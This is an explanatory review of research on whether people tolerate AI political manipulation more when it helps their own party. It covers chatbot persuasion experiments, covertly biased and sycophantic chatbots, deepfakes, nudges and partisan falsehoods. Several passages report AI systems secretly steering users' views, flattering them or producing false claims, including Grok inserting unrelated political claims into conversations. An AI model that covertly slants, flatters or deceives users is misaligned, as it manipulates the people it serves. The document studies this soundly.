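# Do People Tolerate AI Manipulation More When It Favors Their Own Political Side?

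## What tolerance for own-side manipulation means and how it is measured

AI systems can influence political opinion in ways that range from open argument to fraud. A chatbot can argue for a candidate, an assistant can favor one party in its answers without saying so, and a campaign can publish a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Researchers have studied how well these methods work and how much the public dislikes them. A separate question is whether people dislike these methods less when their own political side benefits. If so, wide support for rules against AI manipulation could still fail when the rules are applied, because each party's voters would mostly want them to restrict the other party.

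In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans were randomly assigned to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that they were talking to an AI. A campaign consultant could release the same two chatbots to the public and present both as neutral voting guides. If a Harris supporter then read in the news that one of them had been trying to persuade undecided voters in Pennsylvania, would her view of the consultant depend on which candidate it promoted?

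Lin and colleagues instead tested whether the chatbots could persuade voters, and found that they could. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 issues with UK adults. They measured an average shift of 9.4 points, which they estimate would rise to 15.9 for a system tuned in every way they tried. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, remained.

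Those two studies are already dated, since neither tested models newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with people with proven persuasive skill or long professional experience and strong incentives to win. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from opinions to actions, such as signing a real petition.

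In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion during everyday chatbot use, rather than among people already in a conversation about politics. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation, and four in ten people in the secret-instruction group never encountered a mention of basic income. Covert persuasion therefore looks weak, at least when the chatbot has to stay subtle. But people can still object to an attempt that fails. Attempts at steering are easy to imagine after May 2025, when, according to Velez and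 colleagues, the chatbot Grok began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means any attempt, fair or unfair, to change someone's view. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Deception is causing someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or should know is false. A chatbot that introduces itself as a Harris campaign tool and accurately lists her policies is persuading without manipulating or deceiving. If the same chatbot poses as a neutral voting guide, it is manipulating, even if every sentence it writes is true. Publishing a fake recording of Trump as real is deception.

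The words "should know" matter for AI because a chatbot can produce falsehoods that nobody intended. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the factual claims from their most persuasive configurations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since one model did not become significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. A campaign that tunes a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible can therefore spread a good deal of false information without asking for it, and the campaign should know the risk.

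Philosophers do not agree on what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each kind of account faces familiar counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden, and peer pressure need not trick anyone. The definition above is close to Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal that manipulation is deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Like any definition that joins two conditions with "or", it does not explain what the two have in common.

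Definitions of manipulation that require an intention to trick are hard to apply to AI systems, which may have no intentions. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests looking instead at why a method of influence came into use. If it came into use because it gets results, and showing people good reasons played no part, the influence is manipulative whether or not anyone meant harm. Klenk also objects to equating manipulation with hidden influence, partly because manipulation would then end by definition once people noticed it, and the burden of fighting it would shift to the victims.

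The word "manipulation" already implies disapproval, which creates a practical problem for survey research. A voter who thinks of her own party's chatbot as outreach can sincerely condemn manipulation without noticing that she makes an exception for her own side. Asking for her opinion of "AI manipulation" may miss this double standard, but describing the conduct and asking how acceptable it is will reveal it.

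### The own-side gap

Call the average acceptability rating T, with higher numbers for conduct that people find more acceptable. The own-side gap is then

own-side gap = T(own) − T(other)

where T(own) is the rating when the conduct helps the respondent's side and T(other) is the rating when the same conduct helps the opposing side. If each respondent sees only one version, nobody can adjust one answer to fit the other, and the gap is a difference between two group averages.

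A positive gap could mean that people go easy on their friends or that they come down hard on their opponents. To tell which, a study needs a version in which the conduct helps neither side. With N for the rating of that neutral version,

T(own) − T(other) = [T(own) − N] + [N − T(other)]

The first bracket is leniency and the second is severity. In an invented example on a 7-point scale, people rate the conduct 4.2 when it helps their own side, 3.5 when it helps neither, and 2.9 when it helps the other side. The gap of 1.3 is made up of 0.7 leniency and 0.6 severity. Ratings of 3.5, 3.5 and 2.2 would also give a gap of 1.3, but all of it would be severity. People who answer that way rate manipulation that helps their own party the same as manipulation that helps neither, and are harsher only when it helps the other party.

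N is the least reliable of these numbers. If a scenario names no beneficiary, respondents may assume one, and if it names a nonpartisan company, the company's reputation affects their ratings. An error in N shifts points between leniency and severity but doesn't change their sum, the gap, because N cancels out. The gap is therefore a more reliable finding than any claim about how much of it comes from leniency or severity.

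The gap is also separate from the overall level of tolerance. People who rate manipulation 1.9 for one side and 1.2 for the other show a gap of 0.7, even though they condemn it whoever does it. People who hardly mind manipulation may rate both sides 6 and show no gap.

The conduct also has to be the same on both sides. Lin and colleagues gave their two chatbots mirror-image tasks, but Waldron reports that in all three countries the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A Harris supporter who read both sets of transcripts and was angrier at the pro-Trump chatbot might be judging both by the same standard and responding to the difference in accuracy.

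The party difference is the own-side gap among one party's supporters minus the own-side gap among the other's. Studies can easily get it wrong if they test only manipulation that helps one party. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters of party A rate a deepfake at 4.2 when it helps A and 2.9 when it helps B, while supporters of party B rate it at 5.0 when it helps B and 3.7 when it helps A. Both gaps are 1.3, so the party difference is zero, although B's supporters are 0.8 points more permissive of both own-side and other-side deepfakes. A study that used only the deepfake that helps B would find B's supporters more tolerant by 2.1 points, while one that used only the deepfake that helps A would find A's supporters more tolerant by 0.5. Both results would be correct for the deepfake tested, but neither would show whether one party has a larger own-side gap.

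### Noticing, judging, punishing, choosing

An acceptability rating measures one step in a longer process. Outside a survey, a person first has to notice that an answer is slanted or that a video is fake. They then judge how bad that is and decide whether to punish whoever is behind it, for example by withholding a vote or thinking less of the party. If the source is a chatbot, they also decide whether to keep using it.

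The basic-income experiment shows that these stages are only loosely related. People with the secretly persuasive chatbot were 0.128 standard deviations more likely than those with the ordinary one to rate it as trying to persuade them, and 0.120 more likely to rate it as biased. They trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, but said they were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. A study that measured only trust or message counts would have found no sign that people minded. The persuasion always ran against the user's own view, so the experiment provides no data on reactions to manipulation that favors the user's side.

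Each stage depends on the one before it, so a difference at one stage can be mistaken for a difference at another. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that argues against their politics and another 1,000 use one that argues for them. In the first group 600 people notice the manipulation, but only 300 do in the second, because arguments people agree with sound like common sense to them. Half of those who notice in each group quit, so the first chatbot loses 300 users and the second loses 150. The whole difference comes from how many people noticed, since those who did quit at the same rate in both groups. Someone who compared only the number of users lost could wrongly conclude that people punish the opposing chatbot twice as hard. Better detection or disclosure would help in this case, but not where people notice the manipulation and don't care.

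Behavior can also suggest a partisan gap in tolerance that is absent from people's judgments. A voter may consider her own candidate's deepfake as bad as the opponent's and still vote for the candidate because the alternative seems worse on taxes or abortion. Someone who stays with a slanted assistant may simply like how it writes code. Scenario surveys avoid part of this confusion by telling every respondent what the AI did, so the results don't depend on who noticed the manipulation. However, this means they measure reactions to manipulation that people might never have spotted in ordinary life.

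### When a gap is not tolerance

Even when a survey varies only the party responsible, people may rate their own side more leniently without applying a softer standard to it. Suppose the survey describes a campaign that released a fake recording of its opponent. Some supporters may not believe that their party did it. Others may believe it but assume an innocent mistake, such as a junior staffer who thought the recording was real. Both groups will rate the conduct leniently, but they are judging a different act from the one their opponents have in mind.

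Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyze the general form of this problem. A scenario experiment can isolate the effect of one detail only if changing that detail doesn't change respondents' beliefs about the rest of the scenario, but it usually does. For example, respondents who read that a country is "a democracy" also revise their guess about where it is, because the two are related in the real world. Party labels very likely change guesses about guilt and motive in the same way, though the paper's main example concerns support for war. Dafoe and colleagues found awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario experiments they reviewed.

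They also tested remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details did, but only for those details and others closely tied to them. A deepfake scenario should therefore state that the campaign has admitted making the recording and meant voters to believe it. The survey should then ask respondents how sure they are that the campaign acted knowingly. If their answers still differ by party, they are judging different acts. A third remedy, building a chance event into the story, tended to even out all the background beliefs at once. For example, a contractor could toss a coin to decide which party gets its deceptive chatbot, so that the party label carries less information about who is dishonest.

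Disbelief still matters in practice, because a candidate escapes punishment whether supporters reject the evidence of manipulation or accept it and don't mind. But better proof might change the minds of those who doubt the evidence, while it would have no effect on those who already believe it.

Ruling out both explanations does not by itself establish motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence or applying standards in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments that swap party labels often change other things that affect people's reasoning as well. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by varying the order of information. Someone who is only learning should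 reach the same conclusion whichever fact comes first, whereas a partisan who already knows what her party wants may discount the arguments that follow. In their experiment on real ballot propositions, an endorsement from the respondent's own party had more than twice the influence of a favorable argument, but the order made no difference. Order did matter in a second experiment, where people had to argue for an assigned position. People can therefore follow their party simply because they trust its judgment, and similar inference could explain part of an own-side gap in ratings of AI conduct.

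The remaining rival explanation is cheering, in which respondents know their party behaved badly but rate its conduct favorably anyway to show support. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarizes a 2026 reanalysis by Matthew Graham of 44 studies that tried to discourage such answers. Across 242 questions, the countermeasures reduced measured partisan bias by about 25 percent on average. If acceptability ratings behaved the same way, the invented gap of 1.3 would fall to roughly 1.0. That is a large assumption, because Graham's data concern what people report believing, and researchers can pay for correct answers to factual questions but not to a question about how acceptable something was. A study can instead attach a real consequence to the answer, for instance by asking respondents to sign a real petition against the campaign's conduct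 or to give up a chatbot they find useful.

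## Whether people notice when an AI leans toward their own view

Outside a scenario survey, users have to judge from the text alone whether an AI favors one political side. Older research on news audiences gives some reason to expect that they will be worse at this when the text favors their own side, and experiments with chatbots partly support that.

### Why agreement can pass for fairness

In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of a massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. A common explanation is that people treat something close to their own view as neutral and judge bias from there.

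The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a list of common biases than the average American. Someone who believes she sees an issue as it really is will expect any fair-minded observer to agree with her. She may therefore suspect bias when an AI disagrees with her, but see no reason to look for it when the AI agrees.

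A small formula makes the idea more precise. Place political positions on a line from −3 (strongly Democratic) to +3 (strongly Republican), with the true midpoint at 0. Let a be the AI's position, u the user's, and w a number between 0 and 1 for how far the user's own view pulls her sense of what is neutral. Then

perceived slant = |a − w × u|

In a hypothetical case, a user is at +2 and w = 0.5, so a position of +1 feels neutral to her. An AI at +1.5 seems slanted by 0.5 to her, and an AI at −1.5 seems slanted by 2.5, although both are equally far from the midpoint. An AI at exactly 0 seems slanted by 1, twice as much as the AI at +1.5. The theory therefore makes two separate predictions, that users should find it hard to notice slant toward their own side and that an even-handed AI should seem somewhat hostile to them.

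The students in 1985 all saw the same broadcast and could have argued about it afterwards, but each chatbot user gets her own answer. ChatGPT may remember where a user works and use that in answering when she asks whom to vote for, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. So two neighbors could get answers that lean in opposite directions and never find out.

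### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

The most direct evidence concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and validate the user whether or not it is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, who viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged their beliefs as highly biased.

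Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's view of gun control, while another's had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to alternatives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without either set of instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the last, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts while others only validated or objected.

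Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants still consistently preferred and chose the sycophantic chatbots, and considered them the unbiased ones.

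Neither chatbot favored a party, since the sycophantic one would have agreed with anyone and the disagreeable one would have challenged anyone. Participants were in a sense right to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, but they called the disagreeable one highly biased. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether an AI agrees with everyone or only with supporters of one party. If a campaign released a chatbot slanted toward its own candidate, the candidate's supporters would probably find it much like Rathje's sycophantic version and see it as unbiased too. This is an inference, because the experiments had no chatbot that consistently favored one party.

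Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study probably noticed that the AI agreed with them but didn't regard this as bias. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a political chatbot and then said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly. Mistakes seem to have been more common with chatbots that disagreed, especially those on the participant's own political side, and the researchers suspect that the polite tone made the disagreement less clear. If people can usually tell that a chatbot agrees with them, then Rathje and colleagues' finding mostly reflects how users interpret the agreement, which they take as a sign that the AI has understood the issue.

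The evidence is weaker for the theory's other prediction, that an even-handed AI should look somewhat hostile. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had people prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. The groups were small, so the difference between 5.49 and 5.17 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the chatbot less for being balanced. Trust also differs from perceived bias, since someone can find a source slanted and still rely on it for facts.

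One participant in the opposing group found her chatbot unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once." This kind of reversal is a visible sign of sycophancy, which users don't get when an AI agrees with them from its first message.

### Slant that nobody announced

Rathje's chatbots took the user's side or argued against it fairly openly. A campaign or company with something to hide would probably be more careful. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that case because it tested covertly biased models. The researchers gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the bias by adding hidden text to every message a participant sent, and told participants only that they would be using AI language models.

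In one task, people asked the model about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law). More than 80 percent of their opening questions were only about what the topic was. In the other task, they acted as a city mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then revised the budget after discussing it with the model.

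In both tasks, people shifted toward the model's politics, even when they belonged to the other party. On topics that liberals usually support, talking to the conservative model instead of the neutral one roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift for both Democrats and Republicans. In the budget task, Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

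Models that favored participants' own side also changed their views, though less consistently. Democrats who talked to the liberal model became less supportive of conservative topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the conservative model did not shift significantly on those topics, perhaps because they had little room left to move. On liberal topics, the liberal model had no additional effect because the neutral model had already shifted both parties to the left, even though the researchers had set it up to be neutral and it refused to take a position on 76 percent of the items in a political questionnaire.

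Afterwards, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Among those who used a biased version, 54 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The share who noticed the bias may be lower, because people who suspect every chatbot would also have answered yes.

The 54 percent detection rate combines people whose model shared their politics with people whose model opposed them, so it doesn't show whether people are less likely to notice slant they agree with. If the two groups were the same size, detection could have been 54 percent in both, or 38 percent when the model shared people's politics and 70 percent when it opposed them. The matching rates for Democrats and Republicans don't show this either, because each rate also combines both groups and the rates could match even if both parties often missed slant in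 their own favor.

People can also fail to notice that a chatbot is slanted against their view when the slant is subtle. In the eight-week basic-income experiment, the chatbot with secret instructions always argued against the user, yet its users were only slightly more likely than others to rate it as biased. The large difference that Rathje and colleagues found probably depends partly on how openly the chatbot disagreed, since it is easy to notice when a chatbot keeps questioning your view of abortion.

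Fisher and colleagues' transcripts suggest why careful slant is hard to detect. When GPT-4 coded the budget conversations for persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, the biased and neutral versions did not differ significantly. They differed in which considerations they raised. The conservative model emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal model emphasized equity and vulnerable residents. A voter who cares most about public safety would see little wrong with a list of public-safety considerations, so to detect the slant she would have to notice what the model left out.

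Selecting facts in this way also seems to change opinions more than flattery does. In the last of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) separated the two in AI search results about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. Results that favored one side had a strong effect on attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. An AI that selected facts this way but used a plain tone would keep most of the influence and give users little reason to be suspicious.

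Fisher and colleagues found no evidence that noticing the bias protected people, since participants who recognized it shifted about as much as those who did not. But that comparison is weak because noticing was not randomly assigned, and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. The sample was also small for detecting a partial effect. The study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so neither the size of the shifts nor the detection rate should be assumed to hold for current systems.

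### When people do see it

People saw sycophancy very clearly in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), which conflicts with the view that users cannot see it. The scale has eight statements about a chatbot, for example that it showed excessive flattery or supported the other party's viewpoint. In the study that established the scale, 291 people each read a conversation between a user, labeled A, and a chatbot, labeled B. On a 5-point scale, they gave sycophantic chatbots an average of 4.09 and challenging ones 2.70. The averages were 2.32 standard deviations apart (d = 2.32), a difference rarely seen in psychology. With 295 new people and other conversations, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92, about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

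These raters were reading someone else's conversation and had no stake in whether A was right. The topics were moral and personal, not political, and the statements drew the raters' attention to flattery and agreement. So onlookers can easily spot sycophancy when they know what to look for, but the person being flattered may not notice it, or may not mind it. A good test would vary the onlooker's politics. If people treat their own view as neutral, a Republican should rate a chatbot's fawning conversation with another Republican as less sycophantic than a Democrat does.

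The two studies also measured how the parts of sycophancy relate to trust. Onlookers who saw more flattery and eagerness to please in a chatbot trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. Those who saw more uncritical agreement trusted it about as much as those who saw less, with correlations of −0.01 and 0.02. These correlations can't establish cause, but they fit the idea that people object to fawning much more than to agreement.

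A second piece of counter-evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's behavior either as justified or as unacceptable. After the sycophantic version, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale and rated the AI's moral integrity 9 percent higher. But they did not call it objective more often, as they would have if they took agreement for fairness. In the preprint of the same paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 7 percent of participants described the sycophantic version as objective or unbiased when they wrote down their impressions, compared with 8 percent for the other version, a difference well within chance.

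Both versions of the AI were one-sided by design, yet a few people praised each of them for its neutrality. This is a problem for the claim that people always read disagreement as bias, and a smaller one for the claim that they overlook agreement. The measure is also crude, because it misses anyone who thought the AI was fair but didn't write that down. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory.

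Different topics may partly explain the conflict with Rathje and colleagues. People who ask for advice about a quarrel know they have heard only their own side and may welcome criticism as a sign that the AI is independent, while people who talk about abortion are more likely to recognize criticism as the other party's position. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same people both kinds of conversation.

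An adviser's perceived objectivity affects how much it influences people, even if agreeing with them doesn't make it seem more objective. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read advice about an imagined conflict, and sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on those who saw its source as more objective. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a similar result for politics. Biased search answers influenced people more if they tended to think of machines as accurate and impartial.

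People can also recognize slant toward their own side when asked about its direction. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that Democrats as well as Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in most of the popular models in the study. The evidence suggests that, in political conversations, people who aren't looking for slant tend not to treat an AI's agreement with them as a warning sign. It doesn't support the broader claim that people are generally unable to notice slant in their favor.

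### Doubting the evidence

With deepfakes, the user has to decide whether a recording is real, and the answer may help or hurt her party. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments that Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran with 5,724 Americans in 2020. In the first, participants scrolled through a news feed that could include an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary. The deepfake video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, about the same as a fake audio clip (44 percent) or a written story (42 percent).

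In the second experiment, participants judged whether eight clips were real or fake. One was genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a post-election deal. Half of the Republicans believed it was real, compared with 20 percent of Democrats. A genuine clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19 convinced 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. The parties differed less over the deepfakes than over the authentic clips. The main partisan error was dismissing real footage that hurt one's own side or flattered the other.

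Lucas attributes the pattern to motivated reasoning, but people with different expectations would disagree even if they all reasoned impartially. Suppose that, before watching the clip, a Republican thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Obama would say such a thing, and a Democrat thinks the chance is one in nine. After watching, both judge that the clip is twice as likely to exist if he said it as if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, the Republican should now put the probability that he said it at 50 percent and the Democrat at 20. The starting points are invented to match the split in the experiment, but they show that impartial reasoning can produce a gap of that size.

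People are much more likely to believe a deepfake when its content is plausible. The deepfake that fooled the most people showed Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax policy, and only 21 percent identified it as fake, while 89 percent identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, found a similar pattern when they showed 601 Americans videos of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives. Nearly 70 percent accepted a deepfake in which she called for the parties to come together, but only 38.5 percent accepted deepfakes in which she attacked Democrats or praised Republicans.

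Unlike Barari and colleagues, Hameleers and colleagues found no significant effect of party on whether people judged a video authentic. Of the written responses, 36.2 percent considered whether the video was accurate, while 4.1 percent rejected it out of dislike for Pelosi. These results count against the idea that partisanship dominates such judgments, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large party effect. It also isn't obvious which side would want to disbelieve a video of Pelosi attacking her own party. The Obama clip was a better test because it clearly hurt one side.

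Neither experiment measured tolerance. A Democrat may call the Obama footage fake because she thinks a secret deal would be disgraceful. A Republican who believes the invented scandal about Warren isn't excusing a deepfake that helps his party, because he doesn't know it is fake.

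## Why people excuse lies and hidden influence that help their side

Most evidence on how partisans judge influence they have recognized comes from research on human politicians and government "nudges". None of the experiments in this section involved an AI, so applying their results to chatbots or deepfakes is an inference, though Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke have studied parties' deceptive use of AI directly. The older research is still useful because it changes whom the conduct helps while keeping the conduct nearly the same, and some studies also measure whether people doubt the facts.

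### The same nudge with a liberal or a conservative aim

A nudge steers people's choices without banning anything or changing what the options cost. The standard example is a company that enrolls its workers in a pension plan automatically but lets them opt out. Many nudges work partly because people don't notice them or never get around to changing the default, which is why critics call them manipulative. The complaints came mostly from the left in Britain, where a Conservative government took up nudging, and mostly from the right in the United States, where the Obama administration did.

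Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether this was a coincidence. In their first experiment, 462 US adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as automatic enrollment or telling people how others behave. Each description came with a randomly chosen example. Two of the possible examples had liberal aims (getting poor people to take up food stamps and students to take safe-sex classes). Two had conservative aims (getting high earners to claim a tax break on capital gains and students to take classes on intelligent design, the view that a designer shaped life). So two liberals could read about the same nudge, one with food stamps as the example and the other with the tax break.

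Tannenbaum and colleagues then asked participants to put the example aside and judge the technique "as a general approach to public policy". Participants rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The six answers were highly correlated, and the researchers averaged them into one score. The score therefore measures general acceptance, which includes ethical judgments.

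The example made a difference, so participants had not managed to put it aside. The table shows the researchers' estimates of the own-side gap for people at either end of the political scale, in standard deviations of the acceptance score. Moderates had smaller gaps.

| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative aim | 0.62 | 0.26 |
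| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration enforcing the same law | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior government officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent-design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The second experiment kept the aim constant. Everyone read about a real law that encouraged companies to enroll workers in retirement plans automatically, and only the administration named as its enforcer varied. Both administrations had enforced it. The p-value for the gap was 0.05 after the researchers excluded 73 people who already knew of the law, and 0.12 with them included. The exclusion is defensible, but because the result depends on it, the evidence that a sponsor's name alone creates a gap is weaker than the evidence about aims.

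The officials and mayors were included to test whether people who make policy for a living do better than the public. They don't seem to. Their estimated gaps are larger than the public's, but the estimates from 107 officials and 48 mayors are too imprecise to support that comparison, and the mayors' result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.079).

In the first two experiments, some participants saw a version with no partisan cue, either because the example had no particular aim or because the text said only that "lawmakers" had enforced the law. Among these participants, political leaning had almost no correlation with acceptance (0.00 in one experiment and −0.06 in the other), and in the first experiment people generally rated the nudges above the midpoint of the scale. Liberals and conservatives apparently did not disagree about nudging itself. Principle mattered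 somewhat, since people with more libertarian views liked the nudges less even without an example. But when there was an example, people's opinion of its aim predicted their ratings far better (a correlation of 0.30) than their libertarianism did (−0.10).

Tannenbaum and colleagues think that when people are asked whether a technique is acceptable, they answer an easier question: whether they like its purpose. This fits the data, but there is a more charitable reading. A liberal who sees automatic enrollment used to promote tax breaks for the rich has learned something about how governments might use it, and could reasonably become warier of it in general without changing her ethical standard.

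### Falsehoods told for the party

Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, studied political claims that a newspaper had publicly identified as false. In their first set of experiments, 1,839 Americans read an article about Steve Wooley, a fictional New Mexico state legislator. The article reported that Wooley had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers, and it cited evidence against the claim. Some readers were told that Wooley was a Democrat and others that he was a Republican, and his claim favored his party's position.

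Participants answered three questions on scales from −3 to +3: how likely the statement was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it whether or not it was true, and whether it was justifiable for him to say it regardless of those answers. The first two questions measure disbelief and presumed innocence.

It mattered a great deal whether people thought a claim was true and whether they thought the politician believed it. Galak and Critcher's estimates imply that people rated a claim about 1.2 points more likely to be true when it came from their own side, even just after reading a debunking of it. They were also somewhat more likely to assume that their own politician believed what he said. Much of the partisan disagreement is therefore about whether a statement is a lie at all.

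The researchers then adjusted statistically for both answers. Conservatives rated the Republican's falsehood at −0.13 and the Democrat's at −0.75, while liberals rated the Democrat's at −0.22 and the Republican's at −0.94. These are predictions for people one standard deviation to the right or left of the political midpoint. Conservatives favored their own side by 0.62 points and liberals by 0.72. Both groups rated their own side's falsehoods just below neutral and clearly condemned the other side's. Without the adjustment, people rated their own side's falsehoods as slightly more justifiable than not.

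A single survey question measures doubt imperfectly, so adjusting for the answer could leave some of the effect of disbelief. Galak and Critcher's studies allow a better check. Of the 4,925 people who judged a false claim about policy, 692 thought that it was false and that the politician probably knew it. Even this group showed a gap of about half a point. A Republican who will say that a Republican knowingly lied is probably less loyal than most, so the gap would tend to be smaller in this group than among partisans generally.

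### Which falsehoods get excused

In Galak and Critcher's next two experiments, with 746 people, the gap was larger for false claims about policy than for false personal stories, which suggests that people don't simply favor members of their own party. The stories were about Wooley's own past and gave him a personal connection to gun control or affirmative action. The gap averaged about 0.8 points for the policy claims and about 0.2 for the personal stories, and the latter was too small to distinguish from zero.

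In a larger experiment, with 3,781 people, Wooley falsely tweeted on the afternoon of an election that polling places in an area favoring the other party had four-hour lines, and that anyone not already waiting would be unable to vote. The gap for this tweet was about 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for a made-up statistic about guns and crime. Keeping the other party's voters at home would help Wooley's party at least as directly as the statistic would, but his supporters were less willing to excuse the tweet.

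In a separate 907-person study of the voting tweet, people on Wooley's side were more likely to deny that he had meant to keep anyone from voting. When conduct is bad enough that even supporters would condemn it, they may be more likely to defend the person by disputing the motive.

Galak and Critcher explain the pattern with what they call partisan trustworthiness. They asked how far Democrats could trust Wooley and how far Republicans could, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The sum of the two answers is his general trustworthiness. His partisan trustworthiness is the trust his own party can place in him minus the trust the other party can:

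partisan trustworthiness = trust by own party − trust by other party

A politician who scores 6 with his own party and 2 with the other has a general trustworthiness of 8, the sum of the scores, and a partisan trustworthiness of 4, the difference between them. One who scores 4 with both has the same general trustworthiness but a partisan trustworthiness of zero. On this account, a politician who makes a false claim about the minimum wage signals that he is the first kind and will fight for his party's program, which his own voters see as loyalty and the other party's voters see as a threat.

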